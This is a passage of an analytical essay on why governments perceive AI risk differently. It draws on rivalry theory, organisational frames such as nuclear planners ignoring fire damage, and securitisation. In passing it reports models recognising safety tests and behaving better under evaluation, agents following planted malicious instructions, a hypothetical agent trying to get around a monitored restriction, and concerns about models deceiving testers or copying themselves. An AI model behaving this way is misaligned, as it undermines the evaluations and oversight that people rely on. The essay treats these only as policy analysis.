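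A state far behind in AI can't win by racing, and its own AI programme alarms hardly anyone. It should therefore look for international rules, a powerful ally, or some way to undermine the leaders' advantage. An article in War on the Rocks, an American security magazine, describes Russia as a minor player in digital technology that has concentrated on disruption. Britain is also well behind the United States, but the two are allies. Balance-of-threat theory therefore predicts that British officials would worry less about American supremacy than about what criminals, hostile states or AI systems themselves might do, and what those officials have said mostly fits that prediction.

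These predictions are easier to make now that the record is known. The theory is also weak on perceived intentions. Throughout the interwar period, French officials saw Germany as a greater threat than British officials did. Geography explains some of the difference, but British officials also believed that conciliation could turn Germany into a supporter of the existing order. Once the theory includes how officials read a rival's intentions, those readings also need explaining. Strategic culture or socialisation could be the reason for them, which makes it hard to maintain that culture is unnecessary.

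### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI catastrophe would do a country 100 points of harm, and a rival's lead in AI would do it 20. If the country races, the chance of catastrophe is 5%. If it holds back to test its systems, the chance falls to 2%, but the rival may take the lead. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes for simplicity that a country that races never loses the lead.

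Racing has an expected loss of 5 points, which is 5% of 100. Restraint has an expected loss of 2 points from catastrophe, plus 20 points multiplied by the chance that it gives the rival the lead. The two options have equal expected losses when that chance is 15%, because 15% of 20 is 3, the number of points restraint saves on catastrophe.

| Chance that restraint hands the rival the lead | Expected cost of racing | Expected cost of restraint |
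|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 15% | 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 + 10 = 12 |

Two national security establishments can hold the same beliefs about AI, including how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and still choose different policies. One with a close rival might put its chance of being overtaken at 50% and race, while one with a long lead might put it at 10% and hold back. An outsider who saw only their policies might wrongly conclude that one of them had not understood the danger.

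The 15% threshold is the extra chance of catastrophe (3%) times the harm from a catastrophe (100 points), divided by the harm from the rival's lead (20 points). If the rival's lead did 100 points of harm, the threshold would fall to 3%, and almost any doubt would justify racing. If it did 5 points of harm, the threshold would be 60%.

American officials faced the same rival from the same position, but they disagreed about how dangerous it would be to fall behind when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. According to Jervis, opponents thought the country had a large enough margin of safety that it would not be in danger even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters thought that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

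In January 2026, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a similar observation that whether AI looks like a race depends on whether one expects a "super weapon" and on whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival or a contest for advantage. An essay in Lawfare, an American site on law and security, argues that the economic cost of coming second is modest because few AI products become more useful as more people adopt them, so a first mover can't easily hold the market.

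How bad a catastrophe would be matters as much. If it counted as a loss of 1,000 points, the threshold would be 150%, which no probability can exceed, so restraint would be the better choice in any position. This may partly explain why people who expect human extinction and people who expect a terrible but survivable disaster find it so hard to agree about China.

The calculation also depends on racing being more dangerous than restraint, and the evidence for that is limited. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) consider whether smaller wars would push armed forces to deploy less aligned systems in a hurry. They think this is plausible if safety measures reduce speed or capability, but soldiers also want weapons that behave predictably. They call this part of their argument the most speculative.

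### From different policies to different beliefs

A state's position relative to its rivals can explain why two security establishments with the same beliefs choose different policies. Lushenko found in a survey that senior American officers trusted an AI system about equally whether or not China or Russia also had it. This is consistent with a theory of rivalry, which requires only that officers be more willing to field a system they don't fully trust when a rival has it. The survey didn't measure that willingness.

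But a threat perception is a belief. If Pentagon officials sincerely think that loss of control is far-fetched while British officials think it is a serious possibility, their countries' international positions don't explain the difference unless those positions also shape what officials believe.

One possible explanation is motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence more favorably when it supports a conclusion one wants to reach. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people can believe what they want only if they can find a justification that seems reasonable. The evidence about advanced AI is ambiguous enough to provide one. An officer with orders to field a new model within 30 days would rather estimate the chance of disaster at 2% than at 5%, and could probably defend the lower number with the same test results. An official whose country is behind, and who wants rules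 that slow the leading country, has a motive to settle on 10%.

If a country's position relative to its rivals often shapes its officials' beliefs about AI risk, those beliefs should change when its position does. When a rival releases a surprisingly good model, officials in the leading country should become less worried about accidents, although they have learned nothing new about them. If they move faster but stay just as worried, only their policy has changed. Even if top officials as a group become less worried, there could be another cause, since a government that wants to race can promote people who were never worried.

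### When the rival responds

This calculation treats the rival's choice as fixed, as officials have long done. A 1903 British army memorandum on a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned that neither might build. The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* finds much the same assumption among people who favour an AI race, who commonly claim that China would race whatever the United States did.

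If a rival's choice depends on a government's own, the case for restraint may be stronger, because restraint might encourage the rival to hold back and racing might spur it on. A government that held back would then be less likely to lose the lead, and one that raced would no longer be sure of it. But the rival might instead see a pause as its chance to overtake, and a government that held back would then be more likely to lose the lead than the original calculation allows. To reduce that danger, governments can inspect each other's work and divide a large agreement into small steps, so that each can check that the other has kept its word before risking more.

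Even if the rival is certain to race, the better choice depends on the chance of catastrophe. With the invented numbers, restraint would lose the country 22 points (2 for catastrophe and 20 for the lost lead). Racing would still be better at a 5% chance of catastrophe, but at 30% it would lose 30 points, and the country should let the rival go ahead. Game theorists call this situation Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each driver has reason to look determined, or even to pretend that he doesn't understand the danger. A minister who publicly dismisses the risk of catastrophe might likewise be trying to make the rival back down.

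The other simplification is that a catastrophe in the rival's country does no harm at home, which is plainly false for a pathogen or for AI agents that spread through networks. But if the rival's accident is equally likely whatever one's own government does, it adds the same expected harm to racing and to restraint, so it doesn't change which option looks better.

The choice does change if one's own policy affects how careful the rival is. If racing makes the rival hurry, the harm from racing is more than 5 points, because the rival's laboratories add to the danger. But a careless rival might be more dangerous ahead than behind, in which case the harm from losing the lead is more than 20 points. Someone who accepts CNAS's judgement about Chinese haste could use it to argue for racing.

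A government that fears a rival's accidents also has a reason to help prevent them. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because it would then have less reason to launch them first. The same reasoning could support sharing methods for keeping AI under control, although some of those methods might also make the rival's systems more capable.

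### Officials who say the race cannot be lost

MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that on 23 September 2026 Cameron Stanley, a senior Pentagon technology official, rejected an AI slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", though he accepted that any new technology carries risks. He also said that American companies were ahead and would stay ahead. That month Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, told Politico that AI is a race the United States cannot lose, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava.

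Either official can hold this view and still accept that the danger is real. If China will build the most advanced systems whatever Washington does, and a Chinese lead would be hard to reverse, then the United States could give up a great deal for a little safety by slowing down alone. The 1930s offer some historical support for this view. British leaders, partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War, thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. They tried to avoid an unnecessary conflict with a state they saw as insecure, and Jervis writes that their policy helped destroy Europe.

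Stanley's two claims are in tension, though. If the United States is sure to stay ahead, restraint is unlikely to make it lose the lead, and the case for racing gets weaker. Perhaps he meant that the lead will last only if nobody slows down. By saying "unilateral", he also leaves out an agreement by both sides, much as the railway memorandum did. Senator Bernie Sanders had called on Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause. Stanley may have thought that China would never agree or would cheat. That is a serious objection, but it is a judgement about Chinese intentions that he would need to defend.

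### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of describing AI development as a race. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict might become more likely. They looked for other descriptions that would encourage collaboration, but acknowledged that the race rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies' competition for scarce researchers and China's announced ambition to lead.

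Rousseau's stag hunt illustrates the mechanism. Several hunters can catch a stag and eat well if they all keep their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. If a hunter says he doubts his companions, they have reason to think he will leave first, so they become more likely to leave themselves. Similarly, when American officials say they must win at all costs, Chinese officials may think it more likely that they would suffer for showing restraint. If China then speeds up its AI development, the American officials can say they were right.

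Several American institutions have made similar arguments. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the arms-race narrative gets the risks of AI wrong and creates new ones. CSET's *Mainframes*, from the Georgetown centre where Sam Bresnick works, warned that great powers that think they are in an arms race may neglect safety. But it also treated rhetoric as an indicator of what the public and officials already think, which would make it a sign of their views rather than a cause.

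The available dates don't settle whether the rivalry or the talk of a race came first. In 2017, China announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, so the talk did not come only from Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT's release, the idea that the first country to build human-level AI would gain lasting dominance became a strategy of stopping China from building it first. This suggests that ideas changed American policy, but it doesn't show that American talk changed Chinese policy. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) still debates whether the greatest danger is the race itself or the uncertain period before such AI exists.

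### One position, several frames

Rivalry is least able to explain disagreement within one government. A change in the balance of power could in principle explain why American policy shifted after Biden. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's order on AI. R1 persuaded many people in Washington that the American lead was smaller than they had thought. The alarm may have influenced what the administration did later, including Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, but it came too late to have caused the revocation.

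Hegseth and Gabbard are a harder case because they described the danger so differently within ten weeks of each other, under the same president, with the same rival and much the same American lead. Relative power may well explain why neither suggested letting China go first, but it doesn't explain why only Gabbard warned about machines that act on their own.

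## The case for agencies, routines and leaders

People who look for causes inside the state argue that what officials say about a danger depends on which agency handles it, what the agency's staff already know how to measure, and who is in charge. They would start with the fact that in early 2026 Hegseth ran a department that buys and uses weapons, while Gabbard ran an office that writes warnings.

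### What agencies can do and what they want

The political scientist Graham Allison set out the classic version of this view in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968). Analysts usually explain what a government does as if it were one rational person with a goal, and Allison proposed two other models. In one, a government is a collection of large organisations that mostly do what they have already rehearsed. In the other, policy results from bargaining among senior officials, who see different sides of a problem because they hold different jobs.

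The Air Force's advice to President Kennedy in October 1962 shows how rehearsed routines can limit a leader's options. Some of his advisers wanted a "surgical" air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Air Force planners said they could not promise to destroy every missile, and that a proper attack would take at least 500 sorties. One reason was that their manuals classed the missiles as mobile, so they assumed crews might move some before the bombers arrived. In the second week of the crisis, analysts rechecked and found that it took about six days to move a missile and set it up again. By then Kennedy had chosen a blockade, and the manuals' classification had helped rule out a surgical strike.

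Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond examined all three of Allison's models in *Rethinking Allison's Models* and concluded that the models need substantial reformulation, although they also called his work a landmark in a field that had been mostly descriptive. Allison's basic point, that leaders choose among options their agencies have prepared, doesn't depend on the details of the models.

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen used organisation theory to predict how armed forces behave when civilians leave them alone. Officers would prefer to attack, because an attacker can follow his own plan while a defender has to react to someone else's. They would also resist new methods and pay little attention to how their plans serve political aims. Posen tested these predictions against those of balance of power theory in France, Britain and Germany between the world wars.

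Britain's air defence was one of Posen's cases. The leaders of the Royal Air Force favoured bombers, but in December 1937 a civilian minister, Sir Thomas Inskip, pushed them to spend more on fighters, which they badly needed in 1940. Posen found balance of power theory the more useful of the two theories overall, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain policy by what happens inside the state. His finding suggests that agencies get their way mostly in calm periods, when nobody above them is frightened enough to interfere.

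Posen later argued that armed forces adopt doctrines to reduce uncertainty. According to a summary of his argument by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, soldiers face more uncertainty than other officials, partly because they can seldom practise their work realistically. An AI system that speeds up an existing plan makes an officer's job more predictable if it works, but a warning that the system might pursue its own aims adds an uncertainty that no army has practised for. If Posen is right, officers will be slow to take up that warning unless civilians press them. In January 2026, however, the civilian in charge of the American armed forces pressed them to move faster on AI.

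### How fire stayed out of the war plans

Lynn Eden's history *Whole World on Fire* (2004) describes how American nuclear planners counted only blast damage for about half a century, leaving the known danger of fire out of their calculations. Blast is a wave of compressed air that knocks buildings down. A nuclear weapon's heat also starts fires, which can merge into a firestorm. In Eden's scenario, a 300-kiloton bomb over the Pentagon sets 40 to 65 square miles alight within tens of minutes, a much larger area than the blast flattens. By what she called a very conservative estimate, firestorms double the damage that modern weapons do.

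Eden explains this with an agency's organisational frame, its settled way of defining a problem, which staff build into their routines, models and expertise. The definition Hughes (2006) quotes in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* includes "what counts as problems" and the limits an agency puts on acceptable solutions.

The frame grew out of the doctrine of precision bombing that American airmen brought to the Second World War, which called for knocking out particular factories and railway yards. The airmen also burned whole cities, but the experts they recruited reflected the doctrine. According to *Book Review on Fire* (Brode, 2005), civil engineers who understood how structures respond to shock helped design the targeting method, and the planners brought in no comparable experts on fire.

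These priorities then affected the data. American survey teams in Hiroshima and Nagasaki had instructions to measure blast damage to buildings. They also recorded the fire damage in detail, but Brode notes that in several reports they complained that it got in the way of the blast measurements.

By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence analysts had used the data to give targets a "vulnerability number", from which they could predict blast damage with considerable accuracy. They had no such number for fire. They knew that nuclear explosions start fires, but thought that a fire's spread depended on too many things, such as the weather, to predict.

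The nuclear tests further improved the blast figures. On 17 March 1953, a test explosion in Nevada tore apart a house, and the series of photographs showing it became famous. The testers had made the house highly fire-resistant so that flames would not spoil the measurements. This was good practice for studying blast, but it meant they learned very little about how houses burn.

Declassified documents that Burr (2004) published in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* record how other officials and analysts kept pointing out the omission. In 1952, RAND analysts warned that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm as far as four miles out, and their findings reached President Truman. In 1957, John Morse, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study that had found planners could use smaller weapons if they counted all the effects of an explosion.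 He said the Pentagon had suppressed the study and destroyed every copy.

The best chance to change the practice of measuring damage by blast alone came in 1960, when a new joint staff under the head of Strategic Air Command wrote the first unified nuclear war plan. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of the Navy, told his senior officers that many firestorms would certainly occur beyond the area of blast damage. George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, reported to President Eisenhower that the staff had considered only blast. Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, had the same complaint sent to Strategic Air Command.

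Eisenhower said privately that Kistiakowsky's briefing "frightened the devil out of me", but he had less than two months left in office. In June 1961, under a new president, the planning staff wrote in a study of damage criteria that firestorms "may or may not occur", and kept using blast as its criterion for damage.

Brode, a physicist who had spent decades studying blast, came closest to changing this. In 1983 he and Richard Small argued in a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency that planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage. During the 1980s Brode's team developed a method that would have let the planners include fire in their own number system. In the early 1990s Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled the research. "To my mind, fire is gravy," he said. He thought fire made everything worse but saw no particular need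 to measure it.

Hardly anyone behaved badly by the standards of their job, except whoever destroyed that study. But planners who left fire out of their calculations asked for more weapons than they needed, and the officials who approved their plans did not know how many people would die.

### Whether Eden is right about the planners

Zimmerman (2005), a hostile review also called *Whole World on Fire*, took Eden to be alleging a conspiracy but saw only ordinary government inertia. It pointed out that nobody had reliable methods for calculating mass fires until the 1980s. Brode, who had worked on the problem throughout, also doubted there had been a conspiracy, but he agreed with Eden that early targeting might have looked different if people had studied fire as hard as they studied blast. These methods were missing partly because of the frame, since the agencies paid for research on the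 effects they already cared about.

Hughes suggested a different motive. Planners might have found firestorms too horrible to think about, or feared that the public would turn against nuclear weapons if it knew about them. Eden (2006) replied in *Response to My Critics* that she had considered both ideas and found the military neither particularly sensitive about fire nor afraid that the details of its calculations would get out. She allowed that someone who studied the most senior Air Force officers might find more moral concern than she had found in the lower ranks.

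Eden also sided with Brode on the physics, as she acknowledges, and not everyone accepts his view. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) still lists fires among the effects that scientists don't know well or find hard to quantify. But uncertainty is a poor excuse for counting only blast, as the planners did. If they couldn't tell whether fire would double the damage or add a tenth to it, they had no reason to assume it would add nothing.

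Their best defence is that they wanted to be sure of destroying each target, and a minimum estimate of the damage is prudent for that purpose. But the same estimate is badly misleading for a president who wants to know what the war would do. Something similar could happen with AI if the government judges whether a system is dangerous by relying on a test that an agency designed to decide whether to buy it.

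Bakich argues in a review of Eden's book that such frames are especially hard to change when the harm from keeping them is small or slow to appear, as it was for the planners, since no nuclear war occurred to prove them wrong.

### Near-accidents and an adversary's intentions

Near-accidents could have given the armed forces some of the feedback that a war would have. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan studied American nuclear mishaps and false alarms and found that the organisations involved had learned little from them. On 28 October 1962, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. In November 1979, simulated data again got into a live warning system, at the headquarters of North American air defence, where screens showed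 a massive Soviet attack.

Sagan found several reasons why people learn so little. Officers who report a mistake may take the blame for it, and secrecy prevents one unit from hearing what went wrong in another. Commanders can also treat a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked. They have a point, since none of these incidents led to war. But if a monitor stops an AI agent from getting around a restriction, one official may record a dangerous attempt while another records a successful safeguard. A superior who wants to deploy the system will prefer the second report.

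In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how governments judge each other's intentions, comparing British assessments of Nazi Germany with assessments of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan administrations. Intelligence services paid most attention to the adversary's armed forces, which they had the staff and equipment to count. Leaders relied more on their own theories and on vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings. Reagan came to trust Soviet intentions partly because he had met Gorbachev. Intelligence analysts, who still saw a very large Soviet arsenal, changed their view more slowly.

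In AI, analysts can count chips and data centres much as they once counted missiles. A president gets vivid impressions from company heads or from a summit with Xi. An official could follow both kinds of information closely and learn almost nothing about whether a particular model does what its makers intend, because evidence of that comes from people who test models.

### Who tests the models and who watches the rival

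In the United States, Britain and China, most of the people who test advanced AI work for different organizations from the people who assess foreign threats.

| Country | Who tests advanced models | Main subjects of the tests | Who assesses foreign threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse; weaknesses of Chinese models | Director of National Intelligence, CIA, NSA and other agencies |
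| Britain | AI Security Institute, in the science department | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse; loss of control | Joint Intelligence Committee, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ |
| China | Companies, under the rules of the Cyberspace Administration; state-backed laboratories | Forbidden content; in laboratory research, also misuse and loss of control | Ministry of State Security and military intelligence |

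The American center is the former AI Safety Institute under a new name. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) called the center's role central to how the government evaluates national security risks in advanced models, and urged it to add alignment to its focus areas, including whether models can strategically deceive people. The report came out less than a week after Gabbard's Senate testimony, so the intelligence agencies already had a public position on loss of control while outsiders were still asking the main testing body to make the subject a focus.

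The American armed forces have long dealt with a related problem, unreliable software. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. CNAS thinks the decades of investment in testing since then have worked reasonably well for ordinary programs, whose rules engineers can read. Nobody can read a neural network this way, because it learns its behaviour in training.

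CNAS illustrates the difference with an agent trained to reach a coin in a simple obstacle course. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent reached it every time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. A tester used to unreliable software will check how often a system fails, and this one never failed in training. A more capable version might run to the wrong place faster. An armed force could therefore have excellent data on reliability and none on misalignment, much as the nuclear planners had excellent data on blast.

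The Pentagon's chief AI office, CNAS notes, has a lexicon that defines alignment by whether models represent human preferences or values in what they do. This makes it more likely that Hegseth meant AI behaviour when he told commanders to accept "imperfect alignment", although his memorandum did not cite the definition.

Congress has tried to turn such concerns into duties. The defence authorisation law for 2026 requires the department to develop standard methods for assessing AI models and set up a senior committee on policy for advanced systems. It also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before they buy them. Eden would probably give these requirements more weight than any speech. CISAC's *Underestimating nuclear weapons' effects can cause tragic repetition of past errors*, a summary of one of her articles from the Stanford centre where she worked, argues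 that physicists' understanding is not enough until planners put it into their procedures. But testing a model before buying it only checks that tool, and the law does not make intelligence officers any better at estimating how likely AI is to escape human control elsewhere.

The tests themselves may be unreliable, because models can sometimes recognise them. On some tests for misaligned behaviour, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for the previous model. CNAS cites evidence that models behave better when they think they are being evaluated. An agency that relied on such tests could therefore look for the right danger and still underestimate it.

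It is also unclear who would act on a bad result. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) noted that the American government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI. They asked for a clearer division of duties between departments because they worried that an AI emergency could involve all of them.

Britain's institute employs machine-learning researchers and has tested whether models can copy themselves, so it is probably the government body in these three countries best equipped to notice early signs of loss of control. It has no special knowledge of what a foreign army might do with AI. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials, knows more about foreign armies but is less equipped to notice signs of loss of control. Little is public about how the two bodies share what they know.

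Chinese regulators' routine for assessing AI focuses on harmful content more than catastrophic risk. Since August 2023, companies have needed to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public. A 2024 technical document from the standards committee TC260 lists 31 risks and tells developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Most of the risks concern what a model says, from inciting subversion to discrimination and false advertising. Officials who work this way are more likely to notice a chatbot that insults the Party than one that copies itself. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published research on loss of control and on biological and cyber misuse, but outsiders don't know whether its findings reach the Ministry of State Security.

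### What a new leader can change

Stephen Krasner objected to Allison in 1972 that presidents have more power than the other players, because they appoint the heads of agencies, decide whose advice to hear and can move an issue from one department to another. If so, an agency's view may prevail only because the president allows it to.

The American war in Vietnam is close to a natural experiment, because Lyndon Johnson kept most of Kennedy's senior advisers when he took over in November 1963. In *Leaders at War* (2011), Elizabeth Saunders argues that the two men still saw different dangers there. Kennedy believed that threats grew out of how other countries governed themselves, so he wanted to reform South Vietnam's villages and fight insurgents. Johnson cared more about aggression from outside, and turned to bombing the North. Saunders traces both beliefs to before either man became president.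 However, the war was going much worse by 1965, and Kennedy might have changed his mind.

An AI agency has gone through a smaller version of this. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, dropped "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute and presented the renamed center as a partner for industry. Its scientists still tested models for cyber and biological dangers. In September they published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reporting that agents built on one of them were, on average, 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The institute could have run the same test under Biden. But the Trump administration had asked for studies of Chinese models, so a common weakness of AI agents appeared as a reason to distrust a rival's products.

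Leaders have much less influence over what an agency's staff routinely measure. Eisenhower was frightened by his own war plan and left office before he could change how the planners measured damage. Eden found that presidents' directives gave the military great autonomy over the details of nuclear planning, and she saw no sign that the first President Bush's administration influenced the 1992 decision on fire damage. A president can change how he describes AI risk in a speech, but his staff will need years to build a test for a danger they have never measured. They may keep running the old tests after he has lost interest in the results.

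### Similar agencies in different countries

In every country, armies want better weapons and security services look for foreign plots. If agencies of the same kind have similar interests, those interests can't explain why countries describe AI differently. They may explain only the blind spots that governments share.

The public record partly supports this objection. The four countries' documents on AI probably differ more by type of agency than by country. The military documents are mostly about fighting better, while the fullest accounts of loss of control come from civilian bodies. Gabbard and McCallum of MI5 are the exceptions, since both warned about autonomous machines although their agencies ordinarily deal with people.

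Nor has anyone compared how different countries' nuclear planners treated fire, which is the comparison that would help most in Eden's own case. When a critic asked about other countries, she replied that she had asked historians about Britain but had not searched the archives. A few retired Russian generals had given her answers that became less clear when she asked them to clarify. Britain would be especially informative because its wartime bombers set out to burn German cities. If organisational frames last as long as Eden thinks, British nuclear planners should have taken fire more seriously than the Americans did. If they also left it out, the reason may be the difficulty of the physics or what nuclear planners everywhere want from a calculation.

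A defender of the agencies explanation can reply that countries give the same subject to different agencies. Sunak gave AI risk to a new institute staffed largely by scientists, while in early 2026 the most forceful American statement on AI came from the Pentagon. Such choices would produce national differences even if all armies thought alike and all science ministries thought alike. But this doesn't explain why Sunak chose scientists. He may have done so because Britain had no lead in AI to protect, because he was interested in the technology, or because researchers and company heads had persuaded him that the danger was real.

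## The case for outside experts and companies

On 24 May 2023, Rishi Sunak met in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three companies that build the most advanced AI. The next month his government chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth was a technology investor who had recently written a Financial Times essay calling for the race to "God-like AI" to slow down.

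The fifth explanation starts from meetings and appointments like these, in which security establishments learn about a new danger from outsiders who already have a theory of it. Countries then differ because different outsiders got through, or because officials responded to them differently. This accounts for where officials get their ideas about the danger, which the other explanations mostly leave out. Fear of China might make an official want to build AI faster, but someone would still have to tell him that a machine could deceive the people testing it.

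### Experts who share a theory

Political scientists call a group that brings such ideas into government an epistemic community. Haas (1992) defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project they think will benefit people. Members of a trade association might also share a project, but they don't have to agree about how the world works.

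In Haas's account, governments turn to these experts when a technical problem leaves them uncertain. The experts describe its causes and likely consequences, and officials use this to work out their country's interests. Some experts then take government posts, which helps their view last. Haas points out that officials in this position need someone to interpret a physical or social process, such as damage to the ozone layer, rather than guess at another state's intentions. Loss of control over AI is a problem of this kind.

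The best-known security example is nuclear arms control. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) traces the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences to a group of American scientists and strategists who had worked out their ideas by about 1960. They argued that both superpowers would be safer if neither could destroy the other's retaliatory weapons. Defending cities could therefore be dangerous, because the other side might doubt that it could retaliate and so be quicker to fire. Most senior American officers thought this "odd", because it seemed to mean that they should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles, or defend American cities even if they could.

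Some members of the group became government advisers under Eisenhower and Kennedy. They also met Soviet scientists at conferences and in a joint study group that began in 1965 and lasted ten years. The argument took time to work. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it when Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, put it to him in 1967, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty five years later.

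Adler acknowledges that the Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They thought the Americans were ahead in technology, and they wanted to make their rough equality in weapons permanent. Adler also stresses that the American government selected these experts' ideas as its negotiating position. Other groups had wanted complete disarmament or world government, and had much less influence on policy.

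Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on epistemic communities had looked narrowly at scientists and at single cases. The reliance on single cases is a serious weakness, because scholars tend to pick cases in which experts mattered, and these can't show how often governments ignore experts.

Some people who worry about AI have treated Adler's article as practical advice. *Linkpost*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended it as an account of how experts can influence powerful institutions through strategic action. The post described the arms controllers as similar in many ways to the effective altruism movement, whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk.

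AI researchers don't fit Haas's definition well, though, because they don't share beliefs about cause and effect. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, while Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with him, thought such fears were misplaced. Adler's arms controllers were also divided into factions, so a divided community can succeed. But an official who dislikes one eminent scientist's advice on AI can easily find another who disagrees with it.

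### From a claim to an accepted threat

Experts can convince a government that something is harmful without anyone treating it as a matter of national security. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this further step securitisation. It means presenting an issue as an existential threat so that an audience accepts exceptional measures.

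The process starts when someone with standing, often a minister or a general, claims that something valuable (the "referent object") may not survive and that ordinary politics is too slow to save it. If the people whose consent matters accept this, the government can do things they would otherwise resist, such as keeping secrets or using emergency powers. A speaker who fails to persuade them has only attempted to securitise the issue. The three theorists called the claim a "speech act", and E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes their comparison with making a bet or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act.

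President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came close to this. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report on their largest new models. That was an unusual power to use on software developers, although the requirements were fairly mild. Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, so even a threat that a government has formally accepted can lose that status quickly.

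Stritzel (2007) argued that the theory suffers from internal tensions and is often too vague. If saying the words is enough to make something a security threat, it isn't clear why an audience has to agree, and if the audience decides, the theory needs to explain what convinces it. It may also be hard to identify the audience, which might be only a dozen people for a classified threat assessment. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) gives an example with a much larger audience whose response is still uncertain. American officials have presented European reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, but European firms that have had good experiences with the equipment may not accept this.

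According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the theory's founders worried that the language of security puts the state at the centre and can lead to excessive responses outside normal legal limits. They would therefore have mixed feelings about a campaign to put AI on the agenda of military and intelligence officials.

Macrosecuritisation is the same kind of claim, made on behalf of humanity instead of one state. In *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) explained why most securitisation happens between states. States can easily portray each other as threats, while someone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. No institution can accept the claim for humanity and then order governments to act on it.

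### The scientists who warned of nuclear winter

In the autumn of 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues tried to warn governments that a nuclear war could endanger everyone by blocking sunlight. They calculated that the smoke and dust could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. Several thousand megatons of explosions would be enough, or perhaps as few as 100 if they fell on cities. A country that launched a first strike might therefore ruin itself even if nobody fired back. Much of the smoke would come from burning cities, and American war planners had left those fires out of their damage calculations.

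Sagan described the results in a Sunday newspaper magazine almost two months before the scientific paper appeared. He then argued in Foreign Affairs that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a nuclear winter. Soviet scientists joined a conference in Washington by satellite and supported the findings with their own model. Their support was less independent than it looked, because the Soviet modeller Vladimir Aleksandrov had worked in the United States and adapted an American climate model.

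American officials accepted part of the science but not Sagan's remedy. In a report to Congress in March 1985, Caspar Weinberger's Pentagon agreed that a nuclear war might seriously affect the climate, though it stressed the uncertainties. It treated the danger as another reason to continue existing policy, including missile defence research. Reagan mentioned the danger in an interview that year but didn't change his policy either. In 1986 two American climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, used a better model and found much milder cooling, closer to autumn than winter. This gave officials who had doubted the theory a respectable reason to drop it. Since 2007, researchers using modern climate models have again found severe cooling, although they still disagree about how much smoke the fires would produce.

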